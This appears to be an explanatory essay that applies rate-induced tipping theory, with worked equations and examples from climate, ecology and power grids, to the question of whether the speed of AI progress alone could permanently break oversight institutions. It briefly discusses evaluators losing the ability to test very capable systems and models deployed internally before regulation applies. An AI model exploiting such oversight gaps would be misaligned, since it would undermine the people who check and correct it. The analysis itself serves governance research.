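# Can the speed of AI capability growth alone break oversight institutions?

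## Speed versus level: what the question asks

Rate-induced tipping occurs when a system collapses because conditions change too fast, although it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. As an example in AI oversight, take a regulator that licenses diagnostic software for hospitals. Suppose that AI systems better than most specialists arrive twenty years after it writes its first rules. In that time it can revise the rules more than once, see some products go wrong, and replace much of its staff with people who trained on newer systems. Now suppose that the same AI systems arrive after two years, while the regulator is still consulting on its first revision. Capability reaches the same level in both cases, so if the regulator works in the first and fails permanently in the second, the difference is due to speed.

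The distinction matters for policy because slower progress can prevent a failure caused by speed, but can only delay one that occurs at a certain level of capability. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

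### What changes, and what has to keep up

An oversight institution is a body or shared practice that checks AI and can correct it. Examples include regulators, teams that test models before release, peer review at journals, and professional norms. One set of professional norms is "responsible innovation", which covers foresight, openness and public engagement by developers. ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) compared these norms with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and concluded that they might be structurally inadequate in such a world. It attributed this to speed combined with secrecy and geopolitical rivalry, so it leaves open how much speed alone would weaken the norms.

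The forcing is the changing outside condition that a system must adjust to. For AI oversight, it can be the level of capability (what the best systems can do) or the level of deployment (how widely people use them and for what). Capability growth is how fast the level of capability rises, and deployment speed is how fast the level of deployment rises.

AI capability and deployment don't always grow together. Forecasters disagree about how closely deployment will follow capability, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions. Those who expect fast diffusion point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability and the difficulty of reorganising firms, and to earlier general-purpose technologies that took decades to transform economies.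 Capability can also jump with almost no deployment. AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, as Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, and most regulation applies only at release. Mehta's proposed measure of the damage a model could do multiplies its effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, so a very capable model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero. Mehta adds a small minimum for reach because a company can quickly connect such a model to the outside. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that more limited systems can create difficult control problems at sufficient scale.

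Which pressure matters therefore depends on the institution. A team that tests new models for dangerous abilities has to keep up with capability growth, while a journal that receives machine-written papers has to keep up with deployment, and its problems could keep growing for years after capability stops improving.

### Four meanings of "too fast"

The most common complaint about the speed of AI is that rules lag behind the technology. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* describes innovation speeding up while US federal and state agencies take longer to make rules, so that a rule about a product is often obsolete before the agency finishes it. Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, made a similar complaint about AI in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI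 is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example. Some rules base a developer's risk management duties on how much computation went into training its model. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computation when the model answers, which a threshold on training does not capture.

An institution whose rules always run, say, three years behind AI can go on like that indefinitely if the harm that builds up in three years stays bearable. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI in physical form, splits the delay into an observational lag, an institutional lag and a distributive lag. It proposes measuring them by how late reports arrive, how long institutions take to respond, and how long the gains and losses take to even out.

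The pacing problem resembles an older one, the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. According to Diallo's summary in *The Pacing Problem Is Structural* (2026), nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early on with enough confidence to justify controlling it, and by the time the consequences are clear, the technology is so embedded that control is slow and expensive. Diallo sees the same idea in the "evidence dilemma" described by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Slower growth does not automatically solve the dilemma. Some evidence takes years to gather, such as how a decade with AI tutors affects pupils, and slower deployment lets that evidence arrive while the technology is still easy to control. Other evidence comes only from use. If a fault appears once in a million cases, slower deployment delays both its discovery and the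 technology's entrenchment, so the dilemma remains.

Overload is a different problem, in which work arrives faster than the institution can handle it. An office that can review 100 applications a month but receives 150 adds 50 to its backlog each month and has 600 waiting after a year. If arrivals then drop to 80 a month, the office clears the backlog in thirty months without any reform. Applicants face long delays in the meantime, but the office survives.

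An institution can also fail because the forcing passes a critical level, however slowly it gets there. Mathematicians call this bifurcation-induced tipping. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gives an AI example. In its model, people delegate more work as AI becomes more capable than they are, lose skill through disuse, and then delegate even more. Each simulation holds AI capability constant, on a scale where 1 is expert human performance, so speed plays no part in the result. Human skill settles above 80 per cent of its maximum when AI capability is below 0.80, at about 16 per cent when it is 0.90, and at under 5 per cent when it is 0.95. Recovery is extremely slow even without the AI, because relearning builds on skill that people no longer have.

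If overseers' own skill behaved like this, a slower approach to 0.90 would only delay the collapse. The evidence for the collapse is thin, though. Park and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Scores declined gradually in some countries and rose modestly in others, so the sudden drop remains a prediction.

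Rate-induced tipping can happen without conditions crossing a critical level. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a ball in a valley next to a hill. The ball is the system, the valley floor is its working state, and the hilltop is the threshold beyond which the ball rolls away into another state. A change in outside conditions slides the whole landscape sideways. If the landscape slides slowly, the ball keeps rolling back towards the valley floor and moves with it, which is called tracking. If it slides quickly, the hilltop passes beneath the ball before the ball has moved far, and the ball rolls down the wrong side. The valley still exists in its new position, and the ball could have rested there safely had it arrived in time. In bifurcation-induced tipping, by contrast, the valley disappears.

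The slide also has to be long enough to carry the hilltop past the ball's starting point. In the examples that Ritchie and colleagues studied, a shorter slide causes no tipping at any speed. Their human example is a power grid, so applying the idea to an institution is conjecture. The valley would be a way of working that suits present AI systems. The far side would be another settled way of working that fails to check them, such as a review office that approves by default because applicants, managers and courts have all come to expect it.

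### What "break" and "alone" require

An oversight institution's function is to check AI and correct it, and a regulator can lose that function while keeping its offices, staff and legal powers. An institution is broken if it loses its function and does not regain it after growth slows. This persistence test requires growth to slow, but capability need not fall back to its earlier level. The test must also allow enough time for the institution to recover, because a regulator that normally takes three years to rewrite its rules will look broken one year into a slowdown even if it is well on the way to doing so.

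Because the question is about speed alone, it needs a second test, the same-level comparison, of whether the institution copes, or would have coped, with the same final level reached more slowly. This follows Ritchie and colleagues, who define a critical rate as the speed at which a system tips while the total size of the change stays fixed. For an institution, political will and resources must also stay fixed, where resources must mean the yearly budget, staff and powers. A regulator with twenty years will spend ten times as much in total as one with two, but the extra spending is part of what time provides, and removing it would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

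Political will is the harder condition, because many explanations for weak AI oversight have little to do with speed. Kaal's account of the pacing problem includes heavier evidentiary burdens on agencies and gridlock in a two-party legislature. Chatham House attributes the danger that international AI governance will fail to political economy, above all the power of private companies and the contest between the United States and China, and explicitly not to a lack of foresight. If Chatham House is right about a given institution, that institution would have failed even with twenty years to adapt. Diallo argues nearly the opposite, that governance runs late because its designers made it slow on purpose, whatever the will of the people in charge.

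Speed may also act on political will. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if AI progress begins to feed itself, rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. The strict test holds political will fixed, so it excludes this route to failure even though speed would be the ultimate cause. It therefore undercounts the failures to which speed contributes, but it isolates the mechanism that the theory describes.

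The two tests together separate the four meanings of "too fast":

| Meaning | Same final level, reached slowly | After growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Rules trail the technology | Rules trail by less | Rules catch up |
| Overload | The institution copes if its capacity has had time to grow | The backlog clears |
| Critical level | The institution fails anyway, later | It may stay broken |
| Rate-induced tipping | The institution copes | It stays broken |

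Real cases can move between rows. A long backlog may lead experienced reviewers to resign, which cuts capacity and lengthens the backlog further, until the backlog remains even if arrivals fall. The overload is then lasting, and it counts as rate-induced only if a slower rise to the same volume would have kept the reviewers from resigning.

Researchers can run the same change at two speeds in a laboratory, but not with a real regulator. There, they have to look at another country or industry that reached a similar level more slowly, or argue about what the regulator would have done with more time. Both methods leave room for researchers to see what they hope to find. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of tipping research, reports the criticism that work on social change uses the term "tipping point" too liberally, which is a reason to keep the tests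 strict.

### Who has linked the theory to AI governance

The link has barely appeared in print. It goes back to a 2022 workshop in Banff, Canada, whose organisers wanted to extend the theory beyond ecology. In their report (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2022, in *BIRS Workshop on Rate-induced transitions in networked systems*), they observed that rate-induced transitions were less well known than other kinds of tipping and had fewer applications, with ecology the main exception. Few of the participants had worked on such transitions before.

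The paper that followed, *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023), names AI regulation as a possible case. It presents a general model of systems that adapt to a changing environment, with a box of examples ranging from coral reefs to banks. In a short entry on technology and its governance, the paper states that AI development outpaces regulatory institutions "by many orders of magnitude" and warns of a rate-induced transition whose harms would greatly outweigh its benefits. Elsewhere it suggests regulation to manage the rapid spread of technology and cites the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

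The entry contains no data. It does not name a regulator, measure either speed, or describe the state into which oversight would tip. "Many orders of magnitude" also looks too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities that improve from month to month and laws that take years. Those timescales differ by a factor in the tens or perhaps a hundred, which is one or two orders of magnitude. The authors are more careful in their recommendations. They call for testing rate-induced explanations against alternatives and concede that most of the data for such tests are missing.

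Searches of preprint archives and the wider web up to December 2026 found no later work that applies the theory directly to AI oversight, though some writers come close. *Basic argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that AI already grows faster than society's "adaptive limit". Its author estimates from the length of degree courses, jobs and terms of office that society would need five to ten years to absorb a shock like ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4 followed within about three months. The author calls the estimate a rough intuition. Even if the estimate is right, it establishes only that society lags. Whether a lag ends in collapse depends on where the threshold lies, which the post does not identify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares the growth of AI capability with the growth of society's means of control more formally but leaves the same gap, acknowledging that the comparison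 yields no universal safety threshold.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on the same family of ideas as the Banff group and propose principles for when to regulate and what risk thresholds should trigger regulation. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates a regulator whose late responses destabilise the population it regulates. The delay causes the instability, whatever the speed of outside change. Mehta comes closest to treating speed itself as the hazard, and proposes safeguards, borrowed from bank regulation, that tighten when capability at the leading AI companies surges and relax when it slows. Surges are measured over weeks to a few quarters. The proposal's stated purpose is to dampen racing between companies, and it does not estimate a speed at which oversight would fail.

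## How a system can fail from the speed of change

The ball can fail in three ways. In bifurcation-induced tipping, it loses its valley. In rate-induced tipping, the hilltop overtakes it. In noise-induced tipping, the landscape stays where it is, but random shocks knock the ball about until it goes over the hilltop. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) gave all three their present names.

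Ashwin and colleagues produced all three in one simple climate model, which balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat. When they slowly dimmed the sun, the planet's warm state disappeared. When they added random fluctuations and held everything else constant, the temperature eventually strayed out of the warm state. They also changed how the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature, moving from one fixed setting to another. When they made this change at a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature left the warm state and then recovered, but at 0.19 it never came back.

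Real systems usually face more than one of these dangers at once. In *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, Slyman and Jones (2022) found that random shocks can tip a system even when conditions are changing well below the critical rate, and do so much more often than the same shocks when conditions are fixed. The speed of change therefore affects the probability of tipping in a noisy system.

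### The rate parameter

"How fast" needs a definition because few changes run at constant speed. Growth, for example, may start slowly, accelerate and then level off. Ritchie and colleagues handle this by fixing the size and shape of the change and varying only how quickly it runs. They write the change, or forcing, as λ(rt), where λ is its level, t is time and r is the rate parameter. Doubling r takes the forcing through the same levels in the same order in half the time. A critical rate is a value of r at which the outcome switches between tracking and tipping.

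The speed of the forcing, dλ/dt, equals the rate parameter r multiplied by the slope of the profile at the current point, so the speed can change while r stays the same. The two also have different units. If λ is a score on a test of AI capability, dλ/dt is measured in points per year and r is measured "per year".

Sometimes the forcing is itself a rate. In a model of Atlantic Ocean currents that Ritchie and colleagues use, the forcing is the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic, in millions of cubic metres per second, and r measures how quickly that flow increases. For a journal, the forcing might be the number of papers it receives each month. A journal that receives 1,000 papers every month may have far too much work, but the forcing is constant, so if the journal fails, rate-induced tipping cannot be the explanation.

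### A worked example

The standard example has a single variable, x, which changes according to

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1.

When λ stays at 0, the right-hand side is zero at x = −1 and x = 1. Between these points x falls towards −1, and below −1 it rises towards −1, so −1 is the valley floor. Above 1, x grows faster and faster without limit, which represents tipping, so 1 is the hilltop. Raising λ moves the floor to −1 − λ and the hilltop to 1 − λ. They stay two units apart, so no value of λ removes the valley, which rules out bifurcation-induced tipping.

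Now let λ rise for ever at a constant speed, so that λ = rt. It helps to measure the system's position relative to the moving landscape, by setting z = x + λ. Since dz/dt is dx/dt plus the speed of the forcing,

dz/dt = z² − 1 + r.

The valley floor is now always at z = −1 and the hilltop at z = 1. The drift pushes the system towards the hilltop with strength r, and the slope pulls it back with strength 1 − z², which peaks at 1 halfway up, at z = 0. If r is below 1, push and pull balance at z = −√(1 − r), and the system follows the valley floor at a constant distance of 1 − √(1 − r), however long the drift lasts. At r = 0.75, it trails by 0.5. If r is above 1, the push exceeds the pull everywhere, and the system escapes from any starting point.

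At r = 1 the balance point merges with a second, unstable one at z = +√(1 − r), and above r = 1 neither exists. The valley still exists at every level of λ, but the system can no longer follow it. Ashwin and colleagues therefore warn against confusing this with bifurcation-induced tipping, which it resembles.

The limit of 1 also assumes that the system starts in good condition. If it starts at a position z₀ between the halfway point and the hilltop, the critical rate falls to 1 − z₀². For example, if an earlier shock has pushed the system to z = 0.5, it can follow a drift of only 0.75.

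Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, solved the same problem for any distance μ between the valley floor and the hilltop. They found a critical speed of μ²/4, which is 1 for the distance of 2 used here. Doubling the distance quadruples the critical speed, because in this equation a wider valley also has a stronger pull.

They also describe a system that falls ever further behind without tipping. It follows dx/dt = −(x − λ), where the forcing grows exponentially as λ = e^(rt). Once the effect of the starting conditions fades, x trails λ by a fixed share of λ, r/(1 + r), which is one third at r = 0.5. The absolute gap therefore grows without limit as λ grows. Yet no value of r causes a collapse, because the pull toward λ strengthens in proportion to the gap and there is no hilltop to cross. A widening gap between AI and its regulators would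 therefore not by itself show that oversight is tipping.

### Changes that come to an end

Suppose instead that λ rises from 0 to some final level and stays there. To tip, the system must move from z = −1 to beyond z = 1, a distance of 2, while the slope pulls it back the whole way. Only the drift moves it forward, and the drift can move it no farther than the total rise in λ. A rise of less than 2 is therefore safe at any speed. For example, an instantaneous jump of 1.5 moves the hilltop from 1 to −0.5. The system, still at −1, remains on the safe side and settles into the valley's new position. An instantaneous jump of 3 moves the hilltop to −2, which leaves the system on the wrong side.

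For a shift of 3, then, whether the system escapes depends on the speed of the shift. Slyman and Jones use a smooth ramp that is fastest in the middle, with dλ/dt = rλ(3 − λ). The critical r is exactly 4/3, and at this rate the system follows the straight line x = −1 − λ/3. Substituting this line into the equation for x gives −(r/3)λ(3 − λ) on the left and −(4/9)λ(3 − λ) on the right, which are equal when r = 4/3. The line starts on the old valley floor, at −1, and ends exactly on the new hilltop, at −2. If r is slightly smaller, the system rolls back into the valley, whose floor is now at −4, and if r is slightly larger, it escapes.

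At the critical rate, the forcing is fastest at λ = 1.5, where dλ/dt = 4/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3. This is three times the speed that would make the system fail if sustained, but the system survives because the ramp slows down in time. The system can also survive a shift at a constant speed above that limit if the shift ends soon enough. At a speed of 2, for example, the system takes about 1.57 units of time to go from the valley floor to the hilltop, while the landscape slides 3.14 units. A shift of 3 units at that speed takes 1.5 units of time, so it ends just before the system would have crossed the hilltop.

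Zhang (2023), in *An Application of Optimal Control Theory to R-Tipping*, gives formulas for shifts of any size, from which the following values come:

| Total shift | Critical r, smooth ramp | Top speed of that ramp | Critical constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | None | None | None |
| 2.5 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

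Zhang proved that the last column is a safety limit for every possible profile. A steadily rising forcing of a given total size cannot tip the system unless its speed reaches that value at least once. But reaching it briefly is not enough to cause tipping, as the third column shows. The limit gets closer to 1, the value for endless drift, as the shift gets longer.

Speed therefore matters only together with distance and duration. The rate of AI capability growth, however high, is not enough to predict whether a regulator will fail. Predicting that also requires knowing how far capability will grow before it levels off and how far the regulator is from its threshold.

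### Which systems are at risk

In the example, a shift above 2 moves the hilltop, which is the threshold, past the system's starting point. This condition is called threshold instability. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) proved that, for a broad class of systems with any number of variables, threshold instability means that at least one way of timing the change will cause rate-induced tipping.

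*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek, 2016) had already covered systems with a single variable in more detail. If the valley at each stage of the change still contains every earlier position of its floor, the system is safe at any rate of change. If the threshold at the final level has passed the original floor, so that the system's starting point now leads to a different stable state, a fast enough change causes tipping. In an intermediate case, the threshold passes only some later position of the floor. Tipping can then occur even at a low average speed, if the change is slow up to that position, fast through the dangerous stretch and slow again afterwards.

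Whether a system tips can depend on which quantities change, as well as how much they change. The behaviour of the climate model described above depends on two quantities. Researchers found that changing either one alone cannot cause rate-induced tipping at any speed, but some changes in both together can.

The ecosystem model in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) shows how an ordinary feedback can create such a threshold when the food supply of plant-eating animals improves. Animals such as rabbits eat more when small plants grow faster, but they avoid overgrown bushes, where predators may hide, and cannot reach the tops of tall plants. If plant growth speeds up gradually, the animals multiply and keep the plants short. If it speeds up too quickly, the plants outgrow the animals, which then eat less, so the plants grow taller still and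 the animals die out even though plants are abundant. In simulations by Ritchie and colleagues, the plants' growth rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per day while the animals' death rate rises slightly. The animals survive when the rate of change r is 0.03 per day and die out when it is 0.1. The critical rate is about 0.045.

The theorem on threshold instability has limits that matter for institutions. It guarantees that some forcing would cause tipping, but that may not be the forcing that occurs, and it does not give the critical rate. A system with more than one variable may still tip even if the threshold stays clear of the starting state, and an institution has many variables, such as its staff, rules and budget. Applying the theorem also requires knowing where the threshold is.

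Comparing the speed of the forcing with the speed at which the system recovers from small disturbances does not reliably avoid these difficulties. Wieczorek and colleagues explain that a system can tip even when the forcing changes more slowly than the system recovers, if a small change in the forcing moves the stable state a long way. A modest gain in AI capability could have this effect on a team of evaluators if it made most of their tests useless at once.

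### More than one critical rate

A faster change is sometimes safer than a slower one. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek constructed a system that tips only when the rate of change is between two critical values. As the forcing rises, the valley moves away and then returns to where it began. The system can follow a slow change. A very fast change is over before the system has moved much, so the system is still close to the valley's final position. At intermediate speeds, the system falls behind the valley but moves too far to be near it when it returns.

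Ritchie and colleagues found up to three critical rates when the forcing rises a little past a critical level and then returns to its starting point at a matching pace. A very slow excursion leaves the forcing beyond the critical level for so long that the system tips. A somewhat faster one brings the forcing back in time to prevent this. If the excursion is faster still, the system tips because it can't keep up with its moving stable state. The fastest excursions don't tip the system because it barely has time to react.

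There may not be a single critical rate of change above which a system fails. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves that a population whose habitat shifts far enough can die out because of the speed of the shift, but leaves open whether a single rate separates survival from extinction. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), systems that normally fluctuate in cycles or chaotically have a range of critical values rather than one. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) shows that the boundary between safe and dangerous rates can be a fractal, in which case a tiny change in the rate may reverse the outcome.

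Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek proved that if the valley persists throughout the change, a system that starts on the valley's floor will follow it whenever the change is slow enough. The proof does not cover a change that has been slowed, but not by enough. In a system with several critical rates, slowing the change could even move it from a safe range of speeds into a dangerous one.

### Temporary failure and return tipping

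Tipping does not have to be permanent. Wieczorek and colleagues call it irreversible if the system moves to a different stable state and stays there, and reversible if the system moves far from its original state and then returns. Reversible tipping needs at least two interacting variables. It can happen in peat soil, which can suddenly release much of its carbon when the air warms too quickly.

Similar-looking models can differ on whether a collapse is permanent. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two populations coexist when the rate of change is 0.01, but both die out permanently when it is 0.03. In an earlier model that used the same method, the collapse was only temporary. Evidence that speed caused an institution to fail would therefore not show whether the institution would recover. An institution that recovered after growth slowed would not count as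 broken under the persistence test, however much harm occurred in the meantime.

Quickly reversing the forcing as a system approaches a critical level may prevent tipping, but it can also cause it. The valley moves during the reversal too, and if it moves too fast, the system can fail to follow it back. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call this return tipping. They distinguish it from cases in which the original change would cause tipping if it were not reversed. In some of those cases a reversal can still prevent tipping, and in others the system is past the point of no return.

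For AI, the danger would come from a sudden fall in capability or deployment. A pause would not pose this danger, because it holds both at their present level. A review office might come to depend on AI tools and dismiss the staff who could work without them. If a court then banned the tools overnight, the office might collapse, although it could have coped with a ban phased in over several years.

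### The power grid and the 1990 World Cup

Ritchie and colleagues examine one human system in detail, an electricity grid. Operators must match supply to demand almost instantly because electricity is hard to store. In the model, two generators supply a shared load, and the forcing is the demand for power. Demand rises from 5 to 10 in the model's units, which is still below the critical level at which the normal operating state would disappear. The grid keeps working if demand rises slowly enough for the voltage to adjust, but if demand rises too quickly and then stays high, the voltage collapses and causes a blackout.

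They then let demand fall back to its starting level at the same pace as it rose, at three different rates:

| Rate parameter r | Demand rises and stays high | Demand rises and falls back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Blackout | Blackout |
| 130 | Blackout | Temporary voltage drop, then a long recovery |
| 400 | Blackout | No noticeable disruption |

The same grid can therefore tip permanently, tip temporarily or not tip at all, depending on how quickly demand changes and whether it later falls. Ritchie and colleagues stress that the model is simple and meant to show kinds of behaviour, so its numbers do not predict when a real grid would fail.

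Their real-world example is a near-blackout in England after the national team's World Cup semi-final in 1990. The grid's operators had prepared for a high peak in demand when the match ended, but had not allowed for extra time and a penalty shoot-out. When the match finally ended, demand rose so quickly that they had too little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the limiting factor was how fast demand rose, rather than how high.

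The argument is plausible, but the case is weak evidence for rate-induced tipping. The blackout did not happen, so the grid never reached the other state, and Ritchie and colleagues did not fit their model to data from that evening. The operators had also misjudged when the surge would come, and with a better forecast they might have handled the same surge at the same speed.

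## Models of institutions that adapt, react late or fall behind

The standard examples of rate-induced tipping are systems that follow fixed rules, but a regulator can rewrite its rules, retrain its staff and buy new tools as AI changes. The general model by Vasconcelos and colleagues includes this kind of adaptation and gives a simple formula for the critical rate.

### The lag model

The model has two equations:

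dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − ε)²

dε/dt = α(E − ε)

The variable x measures how well an oversight institution works, E is the level of AI capability or deployment, and ε is the level that the institution's rules, tests and skills are suited to. The difference E − ε is the adaptation lag. The institution closes this lag at the adaptation rate α, and its response time is 1/α. If E stayed constant, an institution with a response time of three years would close 63 per cent of the lag in that time.

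The first equation determines how much lag the institution can withstand. With no lag, the valley floor is at x = 1 and the hilltop is at x = −1. If x is below −1, the institution's performance falls without limit. A constant lag L moves the valley floor to √(1 − L²) and the hilltop to −√(1 − L²). The two meet at 0 when L reaches 1. If L is larger than 1, x falls from every starting point. The largest lag an institution can withstand indefinitely is its tolerance, w. Vasconcelos and colleagues choose units in which w is 1. In other units, (E − ε)² becomes ((E − ε)/w)².

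The second equation determines how large the lag becomes. Suppose that there is no lag at first and that E then rises at a constant speed r, measured in units of E per year. AI progress adds r to the lag each year, and adaptation removes α times the lag, so

dL/dt = r − αL, which gives L = (r/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

The lag grows quickly at first and then levels off at r/α. If r/α is below the tolerance w, the lag never exceeds w, so the critical growth rate is αw. For example, an institution with a response time of three years and a tolerance of six points on some capability scale can keep up with growth of up to two points a year.

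Growth below the critical rate still makes the institution less resilient. At 80 per cent of that rate, x settles at 0.6 instead of 1, and the distance from the valley floor to the hilltop shrinks from 2 to 1.2. A scandal or budget cut that the institution would normally survive could then tip it.

This model assumes that α stays constant, so the institution would eventually catch up with any fixed level of E, and the level alone never breaks it. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that if α falls to zero at some level of E, the system tips at that level, however slowly E reaches it. This could happen in AI oversight. Evaluators who cannot follow the reasoning of a very capable system may be unable to design a good test for it, even with ten more years. Whether a slower pace can save oversight depends heavily on whether institutions can still learn at the capability levels AI will reach.

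### Why a short excess can be harmless

As in the standard example, a system can survive growth above the critical rate if that growth is brief, partly because the lag takes time to build. At twice the critical rate, the lag reaches the tolerance after 0.69 response times, or about two years for an institution with a three-year response time. If the fast growth ends sooner, the lag never exceeds the tolerance. A total rise smaller than the tolerance is safe at any speed.

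The other reason is that performance takes time to fall. If the lag stays 5 per cent above the tolerance, an institution that starts at x = 1 takes 7.9 units of the model's time to fall to −1, below which it cannot recover even if the lag disappears. This takes 1.3 units if the lag is 50 per cent above the tolerance, and 0.6 if it is double. For the institution to survive, the lag has to fall somewhat before then, because the level below which it cannot recover is higher than −1 while any lag remains.

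Suppose that E suddenly jumps by 1.5 times the tolerance. An institution with α = 1 brings the lag back within the tolerance after 0.4 units of time and recovers. For an institution with α = 0.1, x falls below −1 after about 1.7 units, while the lag is still well above the tolerance, and the institution collapses. Speed caused this break according to both the same-level comparison and the persistence test, because the institution could have kept up with the same rise spread evenly over more than 15 units of time, and because x keeps falling after E has stopped rising.

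However, the collapse is permanent because of the shape of the first equation, which Vasconcelos and colleagues assume. After the collapse, ε continues to catch up with E, so the model describes a regulator that eventually has up-to-date rules but no longer works. That could happen if companies had learned to ignore the regulator and its best staff had left. If performance instead depended only on the current lag, it would recover as the lag closed, and the model would describe only a period of bad regulation. Applying the model to a real institution would require evidence that the institution has a hilltop.

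### Adaptation and extinction

Biologists had found a similar relation for evolving populations. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* extends a model by Lynch and Lande in which the traits best suited to the environment shift at a steady speed and the population's average trait follows at a constant distance. That distance equals the speed of the shift divided by the speed of adaptation, which depends on how much the population varies genetically and how strongly selection acts. After a sudden shift, a population must adapt before it goes extinct, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reports that it can do so only if the initial mismatch is not too large and the population starts out large enough.

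Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, modelled how adaptation can prevent tipping. In one of her models, animals reproduce less as their traits become less suited to the environment, and the population collapses if it reproduces too little. Without evolution, it collapses when environmental stress exceeds 1.95, however slowly the stress rises. With evolution, it can survive stress of up to 2.2, but only if the stress rises slowly enough. For example, it survives a rise to 2 at 0.02 per day but collapses if the rate is 0.04 per day. Greater genetic variation speeds up evolution and can prevent the collapse even when stress rises fast. Above 2.2, the population collapses even with evolution, however slowly stress rises. Her models of a predator with its prey and of a shallow lake showed the same pattern.

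Speed therefore matters only when the stress is too high for the population to survive without adapting but low enough for adaptation to save it. Applied to oversight, this would mean that slowing AI down helps an institution only if AI capabilities level off at a point that the institution cannot yet handle but can adapt to.

The collapse is sometimes temporary. When Chaparro-Pedraza reduced the cost of adaptation, populations under stress between 1.95 and 2.46 collapsed if the stress rose fast but later recovered, even though the stress stayed high. This recovery is partly an artefact of the model, in which the population never quite reaches zero and so keeps evolving. She notes that a population that had died out could return only through immigrants with better-suited traits. Similarly, an institution that had lost its experts would need to recruit people who already understood the new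 systems.

Biologists can measure much of what their models require. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* gives a formula for the critical rate that uses genetic variation, the strength of selection and the number of offspring per parent. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* estimates how far real populations lag and compares this with the lag at which a population can just replace itself. The time a regulator takes to revise its rules could serve as an estimate of 1/α. The tolerance is much harder to estimate, because the evidence would have to come from regulators that failed, and x has no agreed unit.

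### Institutions that depend on one another

Vasconcelos and colleagues also connected many such systems in a network where each system's adaptation rate depends on its neighbours. A neighbour contributes fully when its x is 1, half as much when x is 0, and nothing once x has fallen to −1. In AI oversight, for example, a regulator might learn about faults from journals, courts and independent testers, and would adapt more slowly if these stopped working well.

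This dependence lowers the critical rate even before any institution fails. Suppose that all institutions have the same number of neighbours and would have α = 1 if all were in perfect condition. When they share a lag L, each has x = √(1 − L²), so α = (1 + √(1 − L²))/2. The lag holds steady only if the speed r equals αL, which never exceeds 0.65. If α stayed at 1, an institution could follow growth at a speed of up to 1.

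Unequal connections lower the limit further. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated 30 networks of 1,000 nodes, each with a few highly connected hubs, and the transition to collapse occurred at a speed of around 0.475. Poorly connected nodes fail first. A node with half the average number of links has an adaptation rate of at most 0.5, even when all its neighbours are in perfect condition. The hubs fail later, once they have lost the neighbours that helped them adapt. Above the limit every network collapses, and just below it only some do.

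The simulations may overstate the danger to real institutions, because the nodes cannot adapt on their own, whereas a regulator can train its own staff. They may also understate it because, as the authors acknowledge, links can spread shocks as well as help, and better-connected nodes might then fail sooner.

### The choice of scale

The lag model needs a scale for capability, and whether a critical rate exists can depend on the scale chosen. Governance writers often contrast exponential AI progress with oversight that improves linearly. *The Moral Check* (2026), for instance, describes institutional oversight as bound to linear processes. Oversight would then fall ever further behind, but this conclusion follows from the assumption that institutions adapt linearly.

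If capability C grows exponentially at rate g, and an institution closes a share α of the absolute gap each year, the level of capability the institution is suited to eventually settles at a constant fraction of C, α/(g + α). Its relative lag, the gap as a share of present capability, is then g/(g + α). If capability doubles every four months, g is about 2.08 per year. With a response time of three years, α is 0.33 and the relative lag is 86 per cent.

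If the institution adapts on a logarithmic scale, it closes a share α of the gap measured in doublings. The lag then settles at the number of doublings in one response time, which is nine for the same growth and response time.

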